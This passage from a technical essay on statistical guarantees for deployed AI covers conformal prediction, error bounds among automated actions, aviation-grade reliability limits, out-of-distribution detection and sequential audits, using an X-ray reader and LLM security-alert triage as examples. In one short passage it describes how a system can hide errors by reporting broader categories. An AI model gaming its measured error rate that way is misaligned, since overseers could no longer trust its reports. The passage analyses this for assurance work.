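A score can also accurately measure the wrong thing. In an example from Koomullil, a clinical tool splits a recommendation into separate claims and calculates 95% support for it. One claim is that the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range for a drug, but the drug label the tool retrieved contradicts this. The 95% may be calculated correctly, but it isn't the probability that the recommendation is safe.

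Language models have the same problem with entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues that safe abstention requires controlling the error rate among accepted answers. It tunes its acceptance thresholds on held-out data but explicitly claims no formal guarantee.

### Split conformal prediction

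Confidence scores are still useful for ranking cases from easy to hard, and split conformal prediction can turn any such ranking into an error guarantee. For the X-ray reader, with 999 calibration films and an error target α of 1%, the method works as follows.

1. Run the network on the 999 calibration films.
2. Give each film a score of one minus the softmax value of its correct label. Films that the network reads confidently and correctly score near 0, and those it reads confidently and wrongly score near 1.
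3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.99, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.93.
4. For a new film, calculate the same score for each possible label, and keep every label that scores 0.93 or less. In other words, keep every label with a softmax value of at least 0.07.
5. Act only if exactly one label remains.

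A film scored 0.98 for "normal" and 0.02 for "abnormal" keeps only the "normal" label, so the hospital can issue the report. A film scored 0.85 and 0.15 keeps both labels and goes to a radiologist.

To prove this, we rank the new film's score for its correct label among the 999 calibration scores. If the new film is the same kind of film as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions. The chance that it lands in the first 990, and that step 4 therefore keeps the correct label, is at least 99%. An automatic answer can be wrong only if step 4 removed the correct label, so at most 1% of all films will receive a wrong automatic answer.

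The guarantee would hold even if the network's scores were random noise, but most films would then keep both labels and the reader would hardly ever act. Too little calibration data has a similar effect. With fewer than 99 calibration films and a 1% target, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so every film keeps both labels and the system always defers.

The 1% is also an average over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the coverage from one fixed set. With 999 films, just under half of all calibration sets produce a threshold that excludes the correct label more than 1% of the time, and about one in twenty produce a threshold that excludes it more than 1.6% of the time. A hospital that wants 95% confidence in the 1% limit should use the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th. The reader will then defer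 more often, but the 1% becomes a confidence bound in the sense of the X-ray record.

### When new cases differ from the calibration data

The proof assumed that the new film was the same kind as the calibration films. This condition is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. Angelopoulos and Bates describe developers who calibrate a disease model for MRI scans on equal numbers of infants and adults, although 95% of the patients it will serve are adults. If the developers know how the mix has changed, and the link between scan and disease has stayed the same, they can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new population.

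Gradual drift is harder because nobody knows its size. For that case Angelopoulos and Bates give a weaker guarantee:

probability that the correct label remains ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢεᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight on calibration case i, and εᵢ is the distance between the distribution that case came from and the current one, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If every εᵢ is only 0.005 and the weights are equal, the guaranteed limit on exclusions rises from 1% to about 2%. Giving recent cases more weight reduces this increase, but it also shrinks the effective sample and makes the threshold less stable.

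A conformal guarantee needs a separate check that new cases still resemble the old ones. The guarantee also does not protect against the dormant fault described in Shakhovska and colleagues' separation theorem.

### An average over patients

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if she did better than 95% with older patients.

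Earlier work that Barber and colleagues build on proves that no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for each individual without assumptions about the population. When patients' characteristics vary continuously, almost nobody in the data exactly matches the new patient, and the outcome could behave differently for someone with exactly those characteristics. A method that allowed for every such possibility would have to give intervals of infinite expected length.

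A natural compromise is to require the guarantee in every subgroup above a certain size. Tightening the overall target achieves this. If at most 0.1% of all films receive a wrong automatic answer, then the error rate in any group that makes up a tenth of the films is at most 1%, even if all the errors fall in that group. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than this crude approach. For the X-ray reader, the tighter target would move the threshold from the 990th smallest calibration score to the largest, so a single badly misread film could make the reader defer almost everything.

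If the hospital names groups in advance, such as age bands or scanners, it can calibrate separately for each one, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe, although a 1% target requires at least 99 labelled films per group. It can also calibrate on abnormal films alone, which would limit the share of abnormal films that the reader reports as normal. That limit doesn't depend on how common abnormal films are, so it could carry over to a hospital with sicker patients if the abnormal films themselves are similar. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) reviews other compromises, which either add assumptions about the data or weaken the guarantee.

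None of these methods gives the error probability for one patient's film, and neither does the applicability score in the X-ray record.

### How a bound can be empty

The conformal rule limits wrong automatic answers as a share of all cases, including those that the system passes to a person. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, shows how little this can mean. By the definition of conditional probability,

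overall risk = action rate × error rate among actions

A system that issues reports on 2% of cases and gets half of those reports wrong has an overall risk of 1%, so it would still meet the hospital's 1% target. A system that never acts would also meet the target, because its risk is zero.

To remedy this, Li also requires a minimum action rate. If the overall risk is at most α and the system acts on at least a share ρ of cases, the error rate among its actions is at most α/ρ. A 5% risk limit with an 80% minimum action rate allows an error rate of at most 6.25% among actions, and ensures that the system handles at least 75% of all cases correctly by itself. The action rate is easy to measure because it requires no labels. To get a lower bound on it with 90% confidence from m cases, Li subtracts √(ln 10 / 2m) from the observed rate, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,288 cases. The minimum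 action rate and the risk limit still have different kinds of guarantee, and Li doesn't combine them into a single confidence level.

Li tested the rule on security alerts. Six open language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters had to match each alert to an attack technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, or leave it to an analyst. Li ran each model on three benchmark datasets at four risk targets, and tested each of these 72 combinations on five random splits of the data, with 200 calibration alerts each time. In 65 combinations, the risk stayed within the target on all five splits. With a 5% target, the systems handled 83.4% of alerts correctly by themselves on average.

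Three of the systems illustrate what the overall figure conceals. All had an average risk below the 5% target:

| Model and dataset | Alerts acted on | Wrong, as a share of all alerts | Wrong, as a share of those acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, RT-IoT2022 | 96.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mistral 7B, CIC-IDS-2018 | 38.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, RT-IoT2022 | 9.9% | 3.6% | 36.3% |

Gemma-2 passes the risk test even though more than a third of its automatic answers are wrong. A floor of 50% rejects it, as intended, but also rejects Mistral, which is right 99% of the time when it acts. Mistral saves analysts less work than Li wants, but it isn't dangerous in the way Gemma-2 is. The floor is therefore a better test of whether a system is worth having than of whether its actions are safe.

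Under the one-answer rule, accepting more risk can reduce automation. When Li relaxed the risk target from 5% to 20%, average correct automation fell from 83.4% to 74.5%. A looser target lets the calibration step exclude more labels, so more alerts have no label left, and the rule defers those too.

Li also points out that a system can lower its measured error rate without abstaining by reporting broader categories. If it confuses two kinds of denial-of-service attack, the mistake no longer counts when both are reported as "denial of service". In a test with 47,425 alerts and a 5% target, the share of alerts whose errors were hidden this way works out to one alert. The effect could be larger elsewhere, since each dataset in the main experiment had only two or three attack types, while the full catalogue has more than 600 techniques. The experiment also left out ordinary traffic, so it doesn't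 measure how often the systems would mistake harmless activity for an attack.

### Bounding the errors among actions

The more direct solution is to bound the error rate among the cases on which the system acts. Research on selective prediction, in which models may decline to answer, has long examined the trade-off between this error rate and the share of cases answered. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), classical acceptance thresholds don't generally guarantee a bound on the error rate without assumptions about the data, but thresholds based on upper confidence bounds can.

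Angelopoulos and Bates give a procedure. The developer lists possible confidence cut-offs in advance and starts with the strictest. At each one, the developer counts the calibration cases that the system would accept and the errors among them, and calculates an upper limit as in the audit. The scan stops when a limit exceeds the target. Here is an invented example with a target of 1% at 95% confidence:

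| Minimum confidence | Cases accepted | Errors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 0.75% |
| 0.97 | 600 | 1 | 0.79% |
| 0.95 | 800 | 3 | 0.97% |
| 0.90 | 900 | 6 | 1.3% |

The developer would choose 0.95. At 0.90 the observed error rate is 0.67%, but the true rate could still be above 1%. The fixed order matters because a developer who tried many cut-offs and picked the most convenient would probably find one that passed by luck. The scan must also begin at a cut-off that accepts at least about 300 cases, because with fewer cases the upper limit on the error rate would stay above 1% even if there were no errors.

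An error count is too coarse for some kinds of harm. Conformal risk control limits the average of any bounded loss that shrinks as the system's answer becomes more cautious, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that an outline leaves out. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 10%, the developer tunes the system to an observed loss of 9.91%, leaving a small margin that covers sampling error on average. The method can't be applied directly to the share of actions that are wrong, because a stricter cut-off sometimes removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, which raises the error rate.

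*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) describes a version of conformal risk control for changing conditions, which adjusts the threshold after each answer according to whether it was right. This would suit a task with quick feedback, but a hospital learns whether a report was right only for the reports it audits, and often much later.

### From an interval to a decision

Once an organisation has a limit or an interval, it needs a rule for acting on it. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) proposes a rule with three outcomes. The system passes if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the threshold and fails if the whole interval is on the other side. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the result is undecided and the decision goes to someone else.

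The worked example is a certificate for a simulated AI agent whose actions are checked before and after they are taken. The certificate gives a score of 0.808, with a 95% interval of 0.768 to 0.847, and requires recalibration after ninety days. If the threshold is 0.75, the action goes ahead because the whole interval is above it. If the threshold is 0.80, the software escalates the decision because part of the interval is below the threshold, even though the score is above it.

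The width of the interval, as well as the score, can determine whether a system acts. Sokolov and colleagues estimated the scores of both checks from the same 300 test episodes, and the checks use overlapping evidence, so the errors in the two estimates are correlated. To account for this, they resampled the episodes 2,000 times and recalculated both scores each time. Treating the scores as independent would have given an interval of 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11% too narrow. If the lower bound must be above 0.77 for the system to act, it would act when given the narrow interval but escalate when given the correct one.

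The score combines measures of accuracy, robustness and "explainability", which here means how much the predictions change when someone removes input features. It is not an error rate, so 0.808 doesn't mean that the agent is right 81% of the time. A high value on one measure can partly make up for a low value on another. The thresholds are illustrative, and the interval doesn't justify the ninety days, because it reflects sampling error at one date and not how fast conditions change.

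The rule is sound, and it works at least as well for error rates. The hospital's ceiling is 1%, and two misses in 600 reports give an upper limit just above it. The audit is therefore too small to show whether the reader meets the ceiling. Another 100 reports without a miss would bring the limit down to 0.9%, but the hospital would need to have planned this second look in advance, because testing repeatedly until the result is favourable defeats the purpose of the limit.

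### One failure in a billion

Audits of this kind work for error rates around 1% or 0.1%. But in aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running day and night would need 34 years.

In 1993 Butler and Finelli concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that statistical methods could not establish such rates. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures engineers find and fix during development, still require excessive testing.

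Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, partly through a Bayesian argument. If someone starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n clean cases the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A long clean record is therefore good evidence about a much shorter future period but poor evidence about an equally long one. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that one can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

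In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose applying the aviation standard to neural networks. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of operating conditions, and the developer would then test whether the system complies. Separating these tasks is a good idea because it prevents the developer from choosing the limit after seeing the results. Their case study is a car's emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. They say the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for sampling error, to calculate the sample size needed for this limit at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number.

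Showing with 99% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per trial takes ln(100)/10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 billion, trials if none fails. Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 billion billion, because it ignores the low variance of rare-event trials. A computer testing 1,000 images a second would finish the first number of trials in 53 days and the second in 73 million years.

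So 4.6 billion simulated trials are feasible, but making them represent real driving is harder. The method takes images that the network already classifies correctly, adds small random changes such as glare or sensor noise, and estimates how often the answer becomes wrong. This leaves out pedestrians that the network misses even in unaltered images. The method also gives a probability per altered image, whereas the limit is per hour of driving, and a camera may take more than 100,000 images in an hour.

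Levy and Perl's method uses far fewer trials by assuming that, for each image, the network's confidence in its best wrong answer follows a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. The developer can then calculate the chance of an extreme value from the mean and standard deviation. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a value about six standard deviations above the mean. A sample of a few thousand will contain no values that extreme, so testing the sample for normality can't confirm that the assumption holds for them.

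Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption often fails for language models when the changes are typing errors, and that the formal assurance then no longer holds. They cite a check in which the method's estimate was within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figure. That is impressive for an estimate of around 94%, but the discrepancy is 1.7 million times the failure rate in the braking example.

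One of three main replies to this pessimism is that testing is not the only evidence. Engineers may have a mathematical proof about part of the system, or a long record with a similar one. A Bayesian calculation can count such evidence as clean trials already completed. But even if the developer runs a million clean tests, the earlier evidence must be equivalent to about 4.6 billion trials, so almost the whole claim depends on it. Proofs could provide evidence that strong for small networks. Levy and Perl note that researchers have verified exact safety properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, but that the method becomes unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons.

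Using two redundant systems is another way to argue for a very low failure rate, but the argument depends on the systems failing independently. If they do, two systems that each fail once in about 32,000 cases would fail together once in a billion. A developer could demonstrate the individual rates with roughly 100,000 failure-free trials of each system. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at such low rates. If the second system failed in just 1% of the cases where the first one did, joint failures would be about 300 times as common as they would be under independence. Networks trained on the same data could easily share that many hard cases.

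Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designing a system so that engineers can analyse its reliability, with few interacting components and simple relations between their failures. For an AI system, this favours a simple, separately verified mechanism that can block the network's action. Such a mechanism helps only where blocking is safe, as when a hospital can leave an X-ray for the radiologist. If an automatic braking system declines to act, the car may hit a pedestrian.

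For most organisations, the most useful reply is to claim less. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The X-ray reader is a good candidate because its action is limited, a radiologist can check the result, and a busy department may produce 3,000 automatic reports within months. If none of the 3,000 contains a miss, the hospital can claim a miss rate below 0.1%. At 50,000 automatic reports a year, that limit would still allow up to 50 misses, and the hospital has to decide whether that is acceptable.

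## Tests of applicability scores and monitoring

A miss rate below 0.1%, established on a sample of 3,000 automatic reports, holds only for films like those in the sample and only while the reader works as it did then. The X-ray record includes the applicability score and the monitoring state to check these conditions.

### Writing down an operating domain

Aircraft engineers already describe the conditions in which a system may operate. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) adapts this practice to machine learning. Engineers list parameters and give each a range of permitted values. Some parameters describe the surroundings, such as air temperature or the brightness of a camera image. Others describe the aircraft's operation, such as altitude and speed, or its health, such as whether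 the system must keep working after a sensor fails. Engineers may also specify how often each value occurs, because training data could stay within a range but cluster at one end.

One example is a system for take-off, with speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. Not every combination of speed and altitude in these ranges can occur. No runway is as high as 15,000 feet, so the engineers exclude low speeds at that altitude from the domain. If they have too little data from airports below sea level to train a model, the model's domain starts at sea level, and another part of the system has to handle lower altitudes.

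Cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a written domain meant to include them is too narrow if it sets its speed limit there. Software can flag those flights because the domain lists speed. A scaling error is harder to notice. If it turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, an input from far outside the domain looks ordinary, and engineers need a reading from an independent instrument to compare it with.

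The hardest case for monitoring is a relevant parameter that nobody listed. Suppose the take-off model uses only altitude and speed, and all its training data came from days of similar temperature. On a warmer day, its inputs are still within range, but it responds at Mach 0.3 as it should respond at Mach 0.225. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may never detect such inputs. If the software could recognise them, the engineers would already have identified the missing parameter and added it. The main defence is therefore careful work during development, although an impossible output sometimes reveals the problem.

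*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) gives developers a table format for writing domains under the guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It also states that the table must include every safety-relevant attribute for the domain to be complete. A table makes gaps easier to discuss, but nobody can check it for attributes its writers didn't think of.

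Images make the task harder still. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, studied a camera system that spots other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, far too many for anyone to give each a meaningful range. They suggest listing a few measures of image quality, such as brightness and contrast, and training a separate model to learn what familiar images look like. The listed measures are easy to inspect but miss whatever the people who chose them overlooked. The trained model may catch more but will be harder to understand.

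Two of their practical warnings apply equally to X-rays. Developers should measure parts of an image as well as the whole, since a black helicopter against a black background is hard to see even if the rest of the picture has good contrast. They should also record the quality of the original image, because software can bring a dark film's brightness within range without restoring the missing detail.

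### Turning familiarity into a number

The simplest applicability score is the distance between a new input and the training data. A density score estimates how probable the input is, given the training data. It can flag a film that lies between two common types but resembles neither, which a distance to the overall average would miss. A third approach is to train several networks for the same task and measure how much they disagree. Cima and colleagues consider disagreement likely on unfamiliar inputs, but networks trained on the same films can make the same mistake.

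The fourth approach measures distance inside the network. Before it produces an output, a network converts each film into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise the information it has learned to use for the task. Two films can differ in thousands of pixels and still have similar features. This makes the distance more relevant to the task, but the score misses any difference that the features don't capture.

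A small invented example shows how a distance becomes a decision. Suppose the hospital describes each film by two numbers. Across the training films, brightness averages 120 with a standard deviation of 10, and contrast averages 40 with a standard deviation of 5. A new film has a brightness of 135 and a contrast of 30, so it is 1.5 standard deviations from the average on one measure and 2 on the other:

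distance = √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5

The hospital then calculates this distance for 999 calibration films and takes the 950th smallest, say 2.4, as the cut-off. The new film lies beyond it and goes to a radiologist. (A common refinement, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for the fact that brightness and contrast tend to vary together.)

This rule will defer about 5% of familiar films, by the same ranking argument as in split conformal prediction. If the hospital prefers a score between 0 and 1, it can use 1 − distance/12. The cut-off is then 0.80, which is the floor in the X-ray record, and the new film scores 0.79. The scale is arbitrary, so a score of 0.93 doesn't mean a 93% chance that the film is familiar.

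Because the calibration films are all familiar, they determine how many familiar films the rule defers but cannot be used to estimate how many unfamiliar ones it will accept.

### Benchmark results for unfamiliar inputs

Researchers estimate the second figure by mixing images from classes a network was trained on with images from classes it wasn't. They set the cut-off so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) provides a standard set of these tests for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The unfamiliar images are divided into "near" collections, which resemble the familiar classes, and "far" collections, such as close-ups of textures, which do not.

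Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, report these results for five methods:

| Method | Near images wrongly accepted | Far images wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 79.0% | 68.5% |
| NegLabel | 69.5% | 23.7% |
| InterNeg | 65.4% | 17.0% |
| LAPT | 58.9% | 24.9% |
| TINS | 57.9% | 13.0% |

TINS, the paper's own method, uses a model that links pictures with words. It compares each image with the names of the familiar classes and a list of unrelated terms, and treats a closer match to the unrelated terms as a sign of unfamiliarity. It also learns new terms from images that look suspicious as it runs. TINS has the lowest error rates in the table, but it still accepts more than half of the near images.

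Suppose that 20 of a hospital's next 1,000 X-rays come from an untested scanner. If the detector did as well on X-rays as TINS does on photographs, it would pass about 12 of the 20 if they counted as near, and two or three if they counted as far. It would also defer 49 of the 980 familiar X-rays. In the near case, radiologists would receive 57 deferred X-rays, only eight of them from the new scanner.

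Papers often report a more flattering measure called AUROC, which here is the chance that a random familiar image scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. TINS reaches an AUROC of 82.7% on near images, which looks better than an acceptance rate of 57.9%. Anyone setting a gate needs the acceptance rate at the intended cut-off.

Even the acceptance rates need careful interpretation. On another benchmark, TINS accepts only 6.7% of unfamiliar images, but Yang and colleagues chose several of its settings on that benchmark, so the figure is probably optimistic. The rate rose to 9.6% when the benchmark's unfamiliar collections arrived one after another. This matters for certification because the detector changes as it runs. A cut-off set on calibration data in January may not have the same effect in March if the detector has since learned from thousands of films.

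"Near" also has no settled meaning. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, as near to ImageNet. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists it as far, and TINS wrongly accepts only 0.2% of it. Results also depend on which collection is treated as familiar. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses two collections of small photographs, the method accepts 60.1% of CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-100 is the familiar set, but 37.3% of CIFAR-100 when the roles are reversed. An acceptance rate therefore describes a detector on one pair of collections, and a hospital would need to test with films from scanners and patient groups that it has deliberately kept out of the domain.

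A test of such a detector would also need to cover harmless variation. A useful detector should accept an ordinary chest film that is slightly dark and still reject a kind of film that nobody tested. *OpenOOD v1.5* finds that all current approaches struggle when familiar classes change in appearance.

### A familiar film can still get a wrong answer

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same image network, each trained differently on ImageNet. They asked how well each score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, and how well it separates the network's wrong answers from its right ones when every image is familiar. Three of the detectors show how different these abilities are. The figures are average AUROC values, and 50% is no better than tossing a coin:

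| Score | Unfamiliar images against familiar images answered correctly | Wrong answers against right answers, familiar images only |
|---|---|---|
| MSP (the network's highest softmax value) | 90.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN (distance to training images in feature space) | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| GRAM (statistics of features from several layers) | 89.7% | 50.0% |

GRAM is about as good as the others at detecting unfamiliar images but useless for finding mistakes on familiar ones. An X-ray of an adult in the standard position, taken on a tested scanner, could get an excellent applicability score even if a small tumour were hidden behind the heart. The X-ray record therefore needs an error bound as well as an applicability score.

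The softmax value can flag both unfamiliar images and familiar images that the network got wrong, but it does not separate the two well. Its ability to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones drops to 67.7% when the network got the familiar ones wrong. This hardly affects the gate, since both kinds of image should go to a radiologist, but it matters to whoever has to fix the problem, because an untested scanner and a poorly trained network need different repairs.

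No detector was best for every network. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in results, and the pairing of detector and network for another 21%. Krumpl and colleagues also found that detection improved with network accuracy up to the level of the standard version, then declined slightly. A vendor who makes an X-ray reader more accurate could therefore make its applicability score worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

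### Why no detector works everywhere

These failures partly reflect a theoretical limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no method that learns from familiar examples alone can, in general, detect unfamiliar inputs with errors that shrink towards the best possible level as the examples accumulate.

If a tested and an untested scanner can produce the same film, no detector can tell which one it came from. Detection can also be impossible without this overlap. Suppose there are a million scanner settings, half of them familiar, with no pattern to which ones are. A thousand training films reveal at most a thousand familiar settings, and for the rest a detector can do no better than chance. More films would help, but for any number of films, there could be so many settings that the films would cover too few of them.

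An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows that for a standard type of neural network, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this does not help in practice. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under some narrower conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector.

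Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no limit on how much data a method may collect. But they prove that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies at least some known distance from every familiar one. A method can then accept a new film only if it is closer than that distance to a training film. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar film, and it rejects fewer familiar films as the training data grow.

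The drawback is the amount of data required, which grows exponentially with the number of measurements. If ten evenly spaced values cover the range of one measurement, 100 films could cover two measurements, but 20 measurements would need 10²⁰ films. Knowing the distance is also a problem, because a hospital can't measure how far its films are from those of a scanner that nobody has built. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have convenient properties. The contrast between near and far results fits that explanation.

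Cima and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from an engineering perspective. Detectors provide statistical evidence, never a definite yes or no, so developers should estimate the probability that a detector will accept an unfamiliar input. For the X-ray reader, multiplying three rates gives a rough estimate of the errors that unfamiliar films add. If 2% of films are unfamiliar, the detector accepts 58% of those, and the reader gets 20% of the accepted ones wrong, then unfamiliar films add errors on about 0.23% of all films. The hospital can reduce any of the three rates, but the share of unfamiliar films is often the easiest to reduce, for example by requiring staff to register new scanners before use.

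The aviation study also argues that a good monitor cannot make up for a poorly tested network. Recognising danger may be as hard as the original task, and even a perfect monitor would only reveal the network's failures, not fix them. Cima and colleagues want detectors to meet the same high standard of assurance as the networks they protect. They also describe a design for a self-taxiing aircraft whose developers treat the unfamiliarity detector as untrusted and rely on satellite navigation and other checks to enforce safety. Given the error rates above, the taxiing design seems wiser. A system should never act on a high applicability score alone, though a low score is a good reason to defer.

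### Three kinds of change

An applicability score measures one film at a time. Monitoring is meant to detect changes that appear only across many films, and it must distinguish three such changes from one another.

The inputs may change. In winter, for example, an X-ray department may see more elderly patients and more pneumonia. The link between inputs and correct answers may change even if the inputs don't. If radiologists adopt a stricter definition of a normal film, the films look the same as before, but some no longer count as normal. The error rate may also change, and this is what the hospital ultimately cares about.

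A change in inputs does not always raise the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an example in which one class falls from 70% of cases to 30%, but the model still separates the classes well and needs no attention. They argue that a monitor should ignore such shifts, because each unnecessary alarm wastes time and money. They also point out that different kinds of shift often occur together. An epidemic, for example, changes how common a disease is, while mutations and vaccines change its symptoms.

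This is good advice when audit results arrive quickly. When they arrive late, a change in inputs may be the earliest warning, and it is sensible to audit some of the new films before concluding anything about errors.

### A sequential audit

Suppose that radiologists audit a random selection of automatic reports, one by one. The hospital tolerates a miss rate of 0.5% and wants to find out quickly if the rate has risen to 5%. A running score starts at 1. Each audited report multiplies it by the probability of that result at a 5% miss rate, divided by its probability at 0.5%:

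miss: 0.05 / 0.005 = 10

no miss: 0.95 / 0.995 ≈ 0.955

The hospital raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. Two misses in 20 reports are enough:

| Audited reports | Result | Running score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | No misses | 0.76 |
| 7 | Miss | 7.6 |
| 8 to 19 | No misses | 4.3 |
| 20 | Miss | 43 |

This is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Its advantage is that the hospital can check the score after every report. If the hospital instead ran a separate test each month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 months.

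The running score avoids this because its average multiplier is 1 when the miss rate is exactly 0.5%:

0.005 × 10 + 0.995 × 0.955 ≈ 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. If the gambler had more than a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching £20, a plan to stop at £20 would yield more than £1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone checks the results. If the miss rate is below 0.5%, the bets are unfavourable and the chance is smaller still. The films can vary in difficulty, as long as the chance of a miss on each audited report, given the earlier results, never exceeds 0.5%.

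The test is designed to detect a jump in the miss rate to 5%, and its score tends to fall at any steady miss rate below about 2%. A reader that misses 1.5% of the time, three times the tolerated rate, may therefore never set off the alarm. The hospital still needs the regular audit with its 1% ceiling to catch such a reader.

A long clean record also delays detection of a later failure. After 100 reports without a miss, the score is about 0.01, and it would take at least four misses to reach 20. One remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. By a rough calculation, this version detects a jump in the miss rate to 5% after about 44 audited reports on average, but it raises a false alarm about once every 1,400 reports when the true rate is 0.5%.

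Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a more general test that needs no specific alternative such as 5%. Before deployment, the developer calculates an upper limit on the model's original error rate. During use, the software keeps updating a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment, using a formula that accounts for continuous checking. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level even if the data drift in unforeseen ways.

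Because this test uses an average since deployment, it too can be slow to detect a late failure. If the miss rate jumped from 0.5% to 5% after 1,000 audited reports, even the true average would take another 125 reports to reach 1%. Methods designed to detect the point of change can respond faster. With the method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay shortens as the harm grows. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to software that checks AI agents' work, where a decision may be needed before the agent finishes.

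### Late and missing answers

All these tests need correct answers, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that in many fields such feedback is delayed or incomplete. Suppose the X-ray reader issues 50,000 reports a year, about 137 a day, and radiologists audit 5% of them, with results arriving 14 days later. If the miss rate jumped to 5%, collecting 44 reports for audit would take about six days, and the results would take another 14. By then the reader would have issued about 2,800 reports and missed around 140 findings. Doubling the number of audits would save only about three days, while cutting the delay to two days would save 12.

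Missing answers can do more harm than late ones because they are seldom missing at random. If the hospital learns of a miss only when the patient returns, it will never hear about misses in patients who go elsewhere. Late answers can also bias results. A routine follow-up may confirm a correct report within weeks, while a missed tumour can take a year to be discovered, so recent results will look better than they should. A random audit avoids this bias only if radiologists read every film in the sample, including the difficult ones.

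Several research groups have tried to monitor models without using correct answers. Shakhovska and colleagues' label-free monitor, for instance, relies on the model's own uncertainty. Such methods can work when the inputs change, but they cannot detect a rise in errors that comes only from a new definition of "normal", because the films and the network's outputs stay the same.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add that label-free monitors can limit false alarms only by making assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, which are difficult to check. They also typically need many samples. Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise in which a second model supplies provisional answers for many cases and people supply correct answers for a few:

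estimated error rate = apparent rate on the unaudited cases + (true rate − apparent rate) on the audited cases

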